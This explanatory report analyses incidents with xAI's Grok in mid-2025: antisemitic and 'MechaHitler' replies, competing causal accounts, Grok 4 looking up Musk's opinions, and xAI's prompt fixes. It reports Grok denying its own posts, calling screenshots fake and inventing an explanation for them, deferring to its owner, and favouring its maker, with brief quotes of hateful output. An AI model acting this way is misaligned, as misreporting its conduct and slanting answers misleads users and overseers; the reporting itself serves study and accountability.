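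No one has published a count of the posts. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sent to Musk on 21 July, gives the closest figure, saying that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope, probably "every damn time", more than 100 times in an hour. Mei and colleagues' measurements of late-August traffic imply very roughly 26,000 replies an hour, of which 100 would be about 0.4%. Traffic may have been much lower in July, before X opened the bot to everyone, so the true share could be several times higher. Most people who tagged Grok on 8 July probably still got an ordinary answer, but a hundred such posts in an hour is far too many to attribute to a single thread.

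### The response on the day

xAI said it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately began to investigate. It disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM Pacific, at least three hours later. The company has not explained why the bot kept posting during that time despite the round-the-clock monitoring promised in May.

Around 6 PM Eastern, according to Czopek, Grok was disavowing its praise of Hitler. It called the post "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and, writing "as Grok 3", condemned Nazism. The explanation was probably made up, because Grok 3 was still the current model and xAI later said the fault was independent of the underlying model.

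During the shutdown on X, Grok first stopped replying in text and answered only with images, and later it stopped posting images too. Its private services kept running.

xAI first responded publicly at about 7 PM Eastern, through the @grok account. It said that it was removing "the inappropriate posts" and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. It also claimed to be "training only truth-seeking" and thanked X's users for helping it see where training could be improved. The statement contained no apology and no mention of the prompt. Musk did not comment on the matter, although Fox 7 Austin noticed him replying to posts about the financier Jeffrey Epstein at 3:57 PM Pacific. At 2 AM on Wednesday he wrote, "Never a dull moment on this platform."

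Some of the replies were deleted, but the "mustache" reply was still up when Wired published its article. Wired found a notice in place of Grok's first Steinberg reply saying that "the Post author" had deleted it. This suggests that someone with control of the @grok account removed it, rather than X's moderators. It had been unclear who made the May deletions. By Wednesday, The Daily Dot noted, Grok was denying that it had ever posted anything of the kind, although screenshots showed that it had.

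On Tuesday evening xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompts, about two days after adding it. Bluesky user Aaron Reichlin-Melnick pointed out the change, according to the Ars Technica article *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. The order of events that evening is uncertain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that the text replies stopped after the line was removed, but xAI's timing of the shutdown suggests that they stopped first or at about the same time. Either way, with text replies off, users could not see whether Grok behaved better without the line.

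## What caused the July posts

Between 8 and 12 July, xAI and Musk gave several explanations for the posts that are hard to reconcile. On the evening of 8 July, the company thanked X's users for helping it "update the model where training could be improved", according to AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025). On 9 July, Musk blamed people who had manipulated Grok. On 12 July, xAI blamed old instructions and said the model was not at fault, but Musk complained the same day about garbage in the model. Outsiders suspected the "politically incorrect" line or an early release of Grok 4.

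### The retired instructions

In its statement of 12 July, xAI traced the posts to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", apparently meaning software that prepares the model's input. An update to that software, which went live at about 11 PM Pacific on Monday 7 July, added the retired instructions to the bot's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on Tuesday afternoon. The company called the fault "independent of the underlying language model" and said that its other Grok services had kept working normally.

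The retired instructions came to eleven lines. Some were housekeeping, such as a ban on links. Others concerned character: Grok was to be "extremely skeptical" and "maximally based", "based" being approving slang, common on the online right, for speaking without caring who objects. xAI held three lines responsible:

- Grok should tell it "like it is" and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
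- Grok should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and match them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

xAI said it found these lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of a system and rerunning it to see what changes. It published no results, so outsiders don't know how many trials it ran, or how often Grok still wrote antisemitic replies once the three lines were gone.

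The mechanism is still plausible. The thread under Andrew Torba's post, where Grok named Hitler, was already hostile to Jews, and the second line required Grok to mirror the tone, so it copied the hostility. The most likely human reply in that thread was also a far-right one. Grok's ordinary training should have pulled it toward refusing or objecting, but objecting to a Hitler joke sounds a lot like political correctness, and Grok was supposed not to mind offending politically correct people. The rule against repetition then favoured replies that went further than the post above them.

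Each reply also became part of the thread context for the next question, so Grok was soon imitating its own replies. The AI newsletter writer thezvi described this step in *No, Grok, No* before xAI published its account. A model that has just produced extremist text predicts what sort of author would have written it and continues as that author.

One line that xAI did not single out may matter as much as the three it did. It required Grok to mention any "news, backstory, or world event" related to a post, which would help explain why Grok brought up the Texas floods when asked about a woman in a TikTok screenshot. Another line required Grok to admit when it was guessing, but it named the woman as Cindy Steinberg without hedging, so it evidently followed some of these instructions much better than others.

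Some evidence supports xAI's explanation that the fault was in the bot's own code. When thezvi wrote, all reports described the public bot misbehaving while the private version of Grok behaved normally, as such a fault would produce. xAI said it deleted the instructions and then simulated the threads that had triggered the posts. The bot was back by the weekend, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that it was telling trolls who missed MechaHitler that the episode had been a bug.

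But if xAI had retired these instructions, it had presumably once used them. The line about not deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media closely resembles one that, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, was in the prompt two months earlier. The bot failed badly in May too, but it was not recommending Hitler then. Either the instructions produced the July posts only in combination with something new, or far fewer people were provoking the bot when the instructions were last in use. xAI has not said when it last used them.

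The company also said that its staff normally test the bot's prompt "against the distribution of personas on X" before release, but it did not say whether Monday's update went through those tests. If it did, the tests failed to catch a problem that appeared within hours of release. Otherwise, the review that xAI promised in May had a gap, because a code change could alter the prompt without anyone reviewing the new wording.

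### Which posts fall inside the 16 hours

Several of the replies people complained about were posted before the code update. MobileSyrup (2025) embedded some of them with their dates, and *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (Berkowitz, 2025) described others from the holiday weekend.

| Pacific time | Event | Relative to the code update |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok | 3 days before |
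| Saturday 5 July, probably evening | Reply about "anti-white stereotypes" in films | About 2 days before |
| Saturday night or early Sunday | Reply written in the first person as Musk | About 2 days before |
| By the end of Sunday 6 July | Reply about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood | At least 23 hours before |
| Sunday 6 July, afternoon or evening | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line | Roughly 30 hours before |
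| Monday 7 July, 11 PM | Code update restores the retired instructions | |
| Tuesday 8 July | Steinberg, Hitler and "MechaHitler" posts | Inside the window |
| Tuesday 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot | 16 hours after |

Berkowitz dates the film reply to Saturday, but the copy on MobileSyrup is dated 6 July, a Sunday. Both dates are right if Grok posted it on Saturday evening in America, when it was already Sunday in Universal Time. The "Jewish executives" reply has no exact time, but Grok's next answer in the same thread, on why the group supposedly promoted "cultural subversion", is dated 6 July.

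The reply written as Musk was about his dealings with Jeffrey Epstein. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) includes a message that the journalist Kat Tenbarge posted at 5:31 PM Pacific on Sunday, saying that the reply had been deleted. By then it had been public for almost a day. Grok first posted an apology for the "slip" and later a claim that the screenshots were fake.

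The restored instructions can't have caused any of these three replies. None of the three praised Hitler, though, and the posts that did were from Tuesday. So xAI's explanation may be right about the worst posts, but it doesn't account for these earlier replies.

The weekend answers also differ from what Grok had been writing a few weeks before. *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Criticised for Antisemitism Rhetoric and Disability Slur* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in June Grok wrote that claims of "Jewish control" of the media are antisemitic. On 21 June it called the word "retard" widely offensive and largely unacceptable, but after the update it called the word acceptable on X outside harassment. An NBC News article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, shows a similar change in Grok's answers about Hollywood. The article cautions that it is hard to attribute any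 single reply to a single cue. A few pairs of answers to differently worded questions are weak evidence, but they all changed in the same direction.

Grok's replies on Tuesday differed in kind from those over the weekend. In the Hollywood thread, Grok mostly attributed the ugly parts to "critics" and "theories", and thezvi thought that someone willing to stretch could defend those answers as reports of what other people believe. On Tuesday, Grok stated the slur about surnames as its own view. An additional cause that arrived on Monday night would explain the change, but the audience would also explain part of it. The Steinberg posts went viral on Tuesday and attracted crowds who wanted to see what else Grok would write, and more attempts produce more bad replies even if the bot hasn't changed.

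The weekend's changes had not made Grok consistently right-wing either. It blamed Trump's budget cuts for the flood deaths, and Berkowitz noticed that it cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, a strange source for that claim. Something seems to have steered the bot toward certain sources without determining what it concluded from them.

### The "politically incorrect" line

The "politically incorrect" line had been in the published prompts for roughly 30 hours when the code update arrived. Even if Hansen was right to date the line to Monday, it very probably came before the update. xAI wrote this line deliberately for July. It is separate from the retired instruction about offending the politically correct, which xAI says it restored by accident. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* seems to have merged the two when it summarised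 xAI's account.

A commenter on GitHub, quoted by Jackson, joked that those few lines "turn grok into mechahitler". The dates only partly support the idea that they caused the posts. The film reply and the reply written as Musk appear to predate the line, unless the public copy lagged behind the running one. The "Jewish executives" reply could have come after it. That reply contains the odd phrase "critics substantiate", and just before it Grok had called its claim about films "substantiated by extensive critiques". Grok may simply use the word often, but its appearance in both replies is suggestive.

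Some evidence suggests that the line was not enough on its own to cause the 8 July posts. Thezvi was "very confident" that it would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, though this is an experienced user's judgement rather than a test, and other companies trained those models differently. The Decoder found that the prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims after the fix, but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Nothing like the 8 July posts followed in the next few days. This is weak evidence, because xAI had changed other parts of the prompt at the same time.

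Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, doubted that the line was the cause. In a post that thezvi reprints, he pointed out that xAI had made a much larger change two days earlier, when it removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. If he was right, that deletion may have mattered more than the widely quoted line. A model without those warnings is more likely to repeat a far-right account's version of who "Cindy Steinberg" was, including the account's remark about her surname.

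On Tuesday the bot's prompt probably contained both the retired instructions and the "politically incorrect" line, because the update added the instructions to the existing prompt and xAI did not remove the line until that evening. The line permitted the model to make offensive claims, and the retired instructions told it to copy the tone of a thread. The two together are a more plausible cause than either alone. xAI's statement doesn't mention the "politically incorrect" line, and it is unclear whether the company left it in place during the ablations. But xAI's decision to delete the line that evening suggests that staff suspected it at the time.

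### How far users were to blame

Musk gave an explanation on 9 July, replying to a comment that a user had been trying to get the bot to make controversial statements. He wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later blamed "a system prompt regression", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. In software, a regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, so Musk had already blamed a change to the prompt before xAI published its findings.

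Users prompted many of the posts. They supplied the name "MechaHitler", asked the leading question that Grok answered with Hitler, and requested the violent fantasies about Will Stancil. xAI partly attributed the posts to users when it wrote that it had disabled the bot "due to increased abusive usage". Still, a public bot that praises Hitler on request is a defective product, because such requests are predictable. xAI said it tested the bot against the range of personas on X, which presumably includes neo-Nazis.

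The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started some of this unprompted. The Steinberg reply is the best evidence for his view. Grok brought up the surname without being asked and, as CBS News reported, kept returning to the subject after users had corrected it. A bot that was only agreeing with users would not have done that. The first film reply is similar, although the post Grok was interpreting did sound like a conspiracy theorist's hint.

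One possible reply to Johnston is that a screenshot does not show everything the model read. Thezvi warned that messages to Grok can include invisible instructions, and described a case that week in which Grok tagged a well-known jailbreaker (someone who specialises in getting round chatbots' restrictions) under an image with text encoded in it. That is a reason for caution about any single post, but hidden messages are unlikely to explain a theme that recurred across unrelated threads. Live search is a more likely source, and the retired line about related news encouraged Grok to use whatever it found.

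So Johnston's objection rules out Musk's explanation for these posts. It also weakens xAI's claim that Grok reinforced leanings that were "previously user-triggered" in the same thread. It weakens the claim that the retired instructions were involved much less, because those instructions could have affected how Grok used search results even when the thread contained nothing hateful.

### The underlying model

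On 12 July Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a woke chatbot and MechaHitler. He said he had worked on the system prompt for several hours, and he blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model, another term for the underlying model. He expected its next version, V7, to be much better. The next day he described a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense on the internet, a much smaller right-wing one, and little in between. Maginative (2025) reprints both posts.

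Musk's post is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the fault was independent of the model and had been fixed. If a few lines of prompt had caused the problem, deleting them should have ended it, and Musk would not have needed to spend hours rewriting the prompt. Both accounts can be true if they explain different things. xAI was explaining what changed on Monday night. Musk may have been explaining why the bot was so easy to push into extremist replies, or complaining about Grok 4, which had come out three days before. His post doesn't make clear which. Even taken literally, "independent of the underlying language model" means only that the update did not change the model, which would be true even if xAI had already made the model worse in June.

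Training data matters to some extent whichever account is right. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbot models are first trained on unfiltered online text and don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A model can't imitate neo-Nazis fluently unless it was trained on a good deal of their writing. But other companies also train on the open internet, and Musk's description of the data as containing far more left-wing than right-wing text poorly explains why Grok praised Hitler.

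Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested to AP News on 9 July that the faulty update was a "soft launch" of Grok 4, meaning that xAI had quietly switched the bot to the new model before announcing it. She expected that a fix would probably require retraining, and that filters and prompt edits would be "Band-Aids" until then. Walls thought something similar. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports his reasoning that the first-person Epstein reply and Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's posts both showed Grok identifying with Musk.

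A model introduced around 4 July could explain the weekend replies, which the code update cannot. The evidence against this is weaker than it looks. xAI's statement implies that the model was not at fault, but doesn't name the model that was running. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes a Tuesday post in which Grok wrote that "Grok 4 hasn't launched yet", but chatbots are unreliable about their own version. Although the private app behaved normally, the model could have been launched only on the bot.

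The quick recovery seems to count against Ringer, since xAI had the bot back within days and announced no retraining. But xAI released Grok 4 while the bot was wholly or partly out of service. If the bot returned on a different model, the change of model could have improved its behaviour along with the deletion of the lines. A soft launch is possible, but the only direct evidence for it is one strange reply and a resemblance.

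Fine-tuning of Grok 3 seems a more likely cause than an early version of Grok 4. Musk had asked for "divisive facts" to train on, and the published prompts had not visibly changed when the first slanted replies appeared. Thezvi treated fine-tuning as the default explanation, with the prompt changes contributing. Read considered the "divisive facts" theory but noted that retraining is expensive and slow, which is a better argument against training a new model than against slightly adjusting an old one. Thezvi also raised emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in others. This would explain how a push against "woke" answers could lead to praise of Hitler, but there is no evidence that it happened here. A change to how Grok chose its sources could also explain the weekend's replies, without any training.

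The retired instructions are probably much of the reason Grok's posts were so much worse on Tuesday than on Sunday. The "politically incorrect" line and the missing warnings about X posts likely contributed. Something else had changed the bot by Saturday evening, and xAI has never said what.

### The records that would settle it

xAI could resolve most of this from its own files. The most useful would be the complete input that the model received for a handful of posts: the system prompt in force, the thread context and the search results, with times. For the Steinberg reply, that would show whether the surname remark came from an account that Grok had found on X. For the "Jewish executives" reply, it would show whether the new prompt was already running.

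A log showing which model answered tags between 4 and 12 July, and any fine-tuning since June, would confirm or rule out the soft-launch theory. The code change would show when xAI had retired the instructions and who approved their return. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, noticed that the instructions had never appeared in the published prompts, so those prompts can't be used to establish either fact.

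xAI's ablation results would be most informative if they came from running the same threads through the June and July models, each with and without the retired instructions and with and without the "politically incorrect" line. If the June model gives no extremist replies even with every instruction in place, the prompt alone was not enough to cause the July posts. If it praises Hitler, xAI's account of the posts is essentially correct.

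In a letter of 21 July, U.S. senators asked whether xAI had followed a different process for the 4 July update and whether its evaluations before release had shown any warning signs. They asked about the right date, but xAI's technical account starts at 11 PM on 7 July and leaves out whatever Musk was announcing on the 4th.

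## July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Elon Musk's opinions

xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of Wednesday 9 July, little more than a day after it had shut off the @grok bot. Musk told viewers that the most important thing for AI safety was for an AI to be "maximally truth-seeking", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. By Thursday, people trying the new model had noticed that when they asked what it thought about a political dispute, it sometimes searched X for what Musk thought.

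The replies were milder than those of 8 July, and nobody had provoked Grok into them. But xAI had blamed the earlier episodes on lines in the system prompt, and this time nobody could find a line instructing Grok to look up Musk's opinions.

### The discovery

In *Grok* (2025), a blog post of 11 July, Willison traced the finding to the X user @micah_erfan. Willison had heard of it from Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and AI researcher. Howard had asked Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*. Howard also posted that Musk had written every post in the list of X posts behind the answer. The count covers a single answer, so it doesn't show how often Grok consulted Musk's views.

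Willison paid $22.50 for a discounted month of SuperGrok, xAI's subscription, and asked Grok, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." He admitted this was an obvious gotcha question. The first time he asked, Grok searched for Musk's opinion, and the reasoning trace is short enough to read in full.

Grok began by noting that the question called for one word. It wrote that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help because the topic was controversial. It then searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict", although neither the question nor its preceding steps had mentioned Musk. Next it searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which could return only Musk's own posts. The two searches produced 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok gave a reason in its trace only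 after these searches, writing that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer". It then answered "Israel".

heise online's *Controversial topics* cautioned that a model's stated reasoning isn't automatically a true account of how it reached its answer. This applies to Grok's remark about influence, which it may have produced because such remarks usually accompany a search. It applies much less to the searches themselves, since Willison could open the shared trace and read what they had returned.

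It is also unclear whether Musk's posts changed the answer. Grok might have picked "Israel" without them, and nobody reported running the question many times with search switched off. In another run, posted by the X user @wasted_alpha, Grok searched X for posts by its own @grok account instead of Musk's, found nothing recent, searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and answered "Palestine". Two runs are too few to separate the effect of the searches from ordinary randomness, but they show that the one-word answer could change from run to run.

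### Which questions set it off

Within two days, reporters at TechCrunch, AFP and CNBC had run their own tests. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) also describes a second question Howard asked, about the New York mayoral election. CNBC's *Grok 4 appears to seek Elon Musk's views when answering controversial questions* (2025) covers the same race.

| Question | Who asked | What Grok looked up | Answer |
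|---|---|---|---|
| Who do you support, Israel or Palestine? (one word) | Willison | Musk's stance | "Israel" |
| The same question | @wasted_alpha | Grok's past statements | "Palestine" |
| Who should one support, Israel or Palestine? (one word) | Willison | Three web searches and two X searches | Long reply with a table of arguments |
| What's your stance on US immigration? | TechCrunch | Musk's views | Included a section on agreement with xAI's founder |
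| What's your stance on abortion? | TechCrunch | Musk's views | Unknown |
| Who do you support for New York mayor? | Howard | Polls, then Musk's posts | Weighed candidates against Musk's views |
| The same race | CNBC | Unknown | Curtis Sliwa, partly because of Musk's concerns |
| Should we colonize Mars? | AFP | Musk's latest posts | Musk's opinion, given first |
| What's the best type of mango? | TechCrunch | Nothing about Musk | Unknown |

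The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a question about the First Amendment also led Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions.

Nobody measured how often Grok searched for Musk's views. AFP reported that Grok "frequently" consulted Musk, but in AFP's own tests Grok did not refer to him in most cases. CNBC found that Grok did not appear to search for his views when asked many other questions that seemed just as controversial. The published examples probably overstate the rate, because people rarely post a trace that doesn't mention Musk.

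The mango question is a weak control because, unlike the others, it isn't political and isn't about something on which Musk is known to have views. An apolitical question about something Musk posts about constantly, such as video games, would have better tested whether politics was the trigger. The Mars question is also ambiguous, because Musk runs a rocket company whose stated aim is to settle Mars. Anyone researching the subject might reasonably quote him, though not as the main answer.

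Grok's answer to the mayoral question is harder to excuse. In Howard's run, it found that Musk's latest posts did not mention the election. It could have dropped him there if he were only one source among several, but it went on to estimate his view. In an "analysis of candidate alignment", it wrote that the $30 minimum wage proposed by the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, "could conflict with Elon's vision". When it recommended the Republican Curtis Sliwa to CNBC, it similarly praised his focus on crime because this matched "concerns frequently raised by Elon Musk".

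Small changes in wording had a large effect on Grok's replies. Willison kept the subject the same but replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", so the question no longer asked for Grok's own view. Grok then ignored the instruction to answer in one word and wrote a long reply with arguments for each side.

### What the prompt did not contain

After the incidents in February, May and the previous week, the system prompt was the obvious explanation to check, so Willison asked Grok 4 for it. The text it printed described the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI" and did not mention Musk. For controversial questions that needed a search, xAI instructed Grok to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders". The prompt also included a version of the "politically incorrect" line, which surprised Willison because xAI had just removed that line from Grok 3's prompt. He then asked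 for the search tool's instructions, which did not mention Musk either.

A model's copy of its own prompt can be incomplete, and xAI could have stopped Grok from printing certain lines. Willison thought that unlikely here. One line told Grok not to mention its instructions "unless the user explicitly asks for them", which xAI probably would not have written if it wanted to keep part of the prompt secret.

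In a forum discussion titled *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, one commenter wondered whether Grok was sometimes misreading "stakeholders". xAI presumably meant the parties to a dispute, but the company's owner is also a stakeholder. The misreading could explain why Musk appeared among the sources, but it is a poor explanation for why he accounted for 54 of 64 citations, since the same line called for a spread of views. It also doesn't explain why Grok considered what Musk would think of a candidate he hadn't mentioned.

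### Inference or design

Willison's best guess was that Grok's prompt identified xAI as its maker and its training data identified Musk as xAI's owner, so when a user asked for its opinion, its reasoning often led it to look up Musk's. He called this "a weird sense of identity" and thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it.

In the Associated Press article *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that people were expecting opinions from a system that can't have any, so Grok interpreted "Who do you support?" as "Who does xAI leadership support?" On this reading, searching for Musk's views made sense because Grok had misunderstood the question.

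Two observations favour this explanation. When Willison changed "you" to "one", the question was no longer about Grok's own opinion, and the answer changed completely. In @wasted_alpha's run, Grok searched for its own previous statements, which an instruction to consult Musk would not have produced, but which makes sense if the model was working out what "you" referred to and could settle on either itself or its owner.

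Many people still suspected a deliberate instruction, because an xAI employee had shielded Musk in the February prompt and Musk had spent June complaining about Grok's politics. heise online noted that the reports fuelled the suspicion but that there was no further evidence for it. When AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, it replied that this was "not a default or mandated step". This answer is no more reliable than Grok's other answers about its own workings, though it is consistent with the prompt that Willison obtained.

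Even without an instruction to consult Musk's views, xAI could have trained the model to defer to him, and outsiders could not check this without a model card. Tim Kellogg, principal AI architect at the software company Icertis, told the Associated Press that such strange behaviour had usually come from changes to a system prompt, but that this one "seems baked into the core of Grok". He thought that Musk's attempt to build a truthful AI had somehow led it to believe that its values must match his.

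Grok's need to search for Musk's opinions is good evidence that xAI did not directly train it to share them, since a model trained that way would already have them. Grok also searched inconsistently, under one wording and not another, and on some controversial questions but not many others. A company that wanted a mouthpiece would have little use for one that worked intermittently and showed its searches to users. This clumsiness is weaker evidence, because the May edit was clumsy too.

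Willison's account doesn't fully explain the behavior, because a model can know who owns its maker without agreeing with the owner. Something in Grok's training led it to look up Musk's opinion when asked for its own, and xAI could have caused this unintentionally. For instance, xAI might have rewarded answers that sounded loyal to the company, or included a lot of text that treats Grok's views and Musk's as the same. The @grok bot's first-person Epstein reply suggests that the confusion between Grok and Musk was not entirely new with Grok 4, whose reasoning trace may only have made an existing tendency visible.

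### xAI's explanation and the surname replies

xAI did not answer questions from AFP, CNBC or the Associated Press. Its first response was a developer's comment in an updated system prompt, which The Decoder reported on 13 July. xAI wrote that Grok should not automatically form its preferences on subjective questions from the public statements of its developers, Musk in particular. Doing so was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", it wrote, and "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI thus attributed at least part of the problem to the trained model.

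On 15 July xAI posted a fuller explanation, which Willison reprinted. The company said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But because the model knew it was Grok 4 and made by xAI, the company said, it looked for what xAI or Musk might have said on the topic "to align itself with the company".

xAI's explanation is close to what Willison had proposed four days earlier. The two are not fully independent, because xAI's staff could have read his post and were probably looking at the same kind of traces. xAI published no count of affected answers and no tests. It described how the model reasoned but not why a model with no opinion would align itself with the company, which only xAI could explain. The explanation also does not easily fit AFP's question about Mars, which did not ask what Grok thought.

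The statement addressed a second fault. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. xAI said these searches picked up "a viral meme" in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", as the @grok bot had done on 8 July. Willison called this "the Hitler surname problem".

The conditions that xAI had blamed for the posts of 8 July were absent from the surname replies. The question was harmless, and there was no hostile thread to mirror. Grok 4 answered from what people had written about its predecessor, which that week was mostly about Hitler. The surname replies and the searches for Musk's opinions seem to have had the same cause. When a user asked for an opinion or a surname, which Grok did not have, it searched for one in statements by or about the people and products it associated with itself.

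xAI dealt with both by editing prompts. For the opinions, it added a line saying that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis", and not "from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The next sentence read: "If asked about such preferences, provide your own reasoned perspective."

To address the surname replies, xAI changed a separate Grok 4 prompt file. xAI warned Grok against using outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and told it to "Trust your own knowledge and values" and avoid searching the web or X in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked". *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces the published prompt with these words. xAI gave no reason for the addition, but it would make sense if users could still talk Grok into searching for information about itself.

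The second edit keeps jokes about Grok's surname out of its answers, but it also keeps out accurate reporting. If Grok is not allowed to search for information about its own behaviour, a user who asks what it posted on 8 July gets an answer without current sources, from a model that may not have seen the coverage in training.

The first edit is odd because Grok had started from the premise that it had no opinions in Willison's trace, and xAI responded by instructing it to give its own. With Musk's posts excluded, those opinions come mostly from training. Users could see the searches for Musk, but a slant that xAI had trained into the model would leave no comparable evidence in the trace.

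### Whether the fix worked

The Decoder's headline reported that Grok 4 was no longer searching for Musk's views, but it attributed this to xAI. No published test appears to have repeated the questions of 10 and 11 July after the change with enough runs to show that the searches had stopped. xAI said it was monitoring the model and would make further adjustments. It evidently didn't consider the problem solved, since a later version of Grok's system prompt kept the ban in stronger terms. On contentious questions that did not require a search, the prompt told Grok to "NOT search for or rely on" the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok responses.

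The edit to xAI's chat prompt also would not protect developers who use the API with their own instructions. The promised fix to the underlying model would protect them, but the 15 July statement mentioned only changes to prompts. Willison told the Associated Press that he would need more transparency before building software on Grok, however strong its test results, because customers don't want it "deciding to search for what Musk thinks about issues".

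A proper retest would not have been difficult. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test to detect changes in a chatbot's instructions from its answers alone. They put the same open-ended questions to a model many times under two versions of a prompt, converted the answers into numerical vectors representing their meaning, and checked whether the two sets differed by more than chance. They compared the published Grok 4 prompt with a copy slanted toward conservative Christianity, and the method flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't. The same method could show whether Grok's answers changed after 15 July, but not whether they moved away from Musk's views. That would require counting the searches for his views in the traces.

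The nearest later evidence is about whether models favour the company that made them, not whether they search for its owner's opinions. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, showed 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models made by those companies, and had other AI models score how favourably each discussed them. On their partiality scale, 0 means that a company's models treat its own bad press like everyone else's, and 1 means that they are wholly favourable to their own company and wholly unfavourable to the rest. xAI's three models, all newer than Grok 4, scored 0.148, the highest of the seven companies and about four times OpenAI's 0.036. DeepSeek and Anthropic fell in between, and the study detected no effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

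Finke and Casper could not determine the cause of the bias. They considered that a company might intend it, that the company's choice of training data or instructions might produce it incidentally, or that the model might develop it as a goal of its own. The incidental explanation also seems to fit the Musk searches best, for the reasons above, but their result doesn't settle the earlier question, because a model can favor its maker without looking up its maker's opinions.

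One of the researchers' stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering on Israel and Gaza. They asked Grok 4.3 how a user should change their behaviour toward xAI in light of it, and told it to take a single position. It recommended no changes, calling the episode "a transient reasoning quirk that xAI detected, publicly acknowledged, and fixed". The researchers had picked this reply as the most favourable one from xAI's newest model, so it isn't typical. It is also wrong about who detected the quirk. Users had documented it by 10 July, five days before xAI's statement.

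## August to November 2025: the suspension, the praise of Musk and the French Holocaust replies

xAI called the July posts an isolated incident when it apologised for them, according to The Decoder. By the middle of that month it had deleted the retired instructions, said it was banning hate speech before Grok posted, and told Grok 4 not to take its opinions from Musk or its description of itself from the web. The @grok bot was in the news again in August, and twice in one week of November. The bot may not have caused its August suspension, but in November it posted a reply that denied the purpose of the Auschwitz gas chambers and drew about a million views.

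### The suspension of 11 August

X suspended the @grok account on Monday 11 August. Herbert (2025), relaying *Rolling Stone*, reports that the suspension lasted roughly 15 minutes. Meanwhile, the account's page carried X's standard notice about accounts that violate its rules. When the account returned, it lacked its blue verification mark for a while. Its first post after returning was "Zup beaches, I'm back and more based than ever!", according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025).

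When users asked Grok what had happened, it gave at least three contradictory answers, according to Gizmodo. One blamed "inappropriate posts", which xAI had supposedly removed before adding safeguards against hate speech. This is close to what xAI announced on 8 July, so the model may have reused that explanation. The most widely quoted answer was that Grok had accused Israel and the United States of committing genocide in Gaza. Daily Sabah's *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post* reports another reply, which blamed an "automated flag" that had mistaken a reference to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for hate speech. Grok also accused Musk of "censoring me", according to *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), an AFP report in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

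Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok did not know the reason for it. He was very likely right about Grok. Any record of the reason would be in X's moderation system, which the model presumably can't read, and Grok could have found the reason through search only if someone who knew it had posted it.

But Musk didn't explain what the error was or who made it, and X's press team did not immediately respond to The Hill. The Indian site BOOM left open whether the cause was X's rules, mass reporting by users or a technical glitch. Musk's comment doesn't rule out the Gaza explanation, since an automated system that suspended Grok over a reply about Gaza would also have made a dumb error. Still, the only evidence for that explanation is what Grok told users, and several headlines made it seem better supported by reporting that the suspension came "after" the Gaza remarks.

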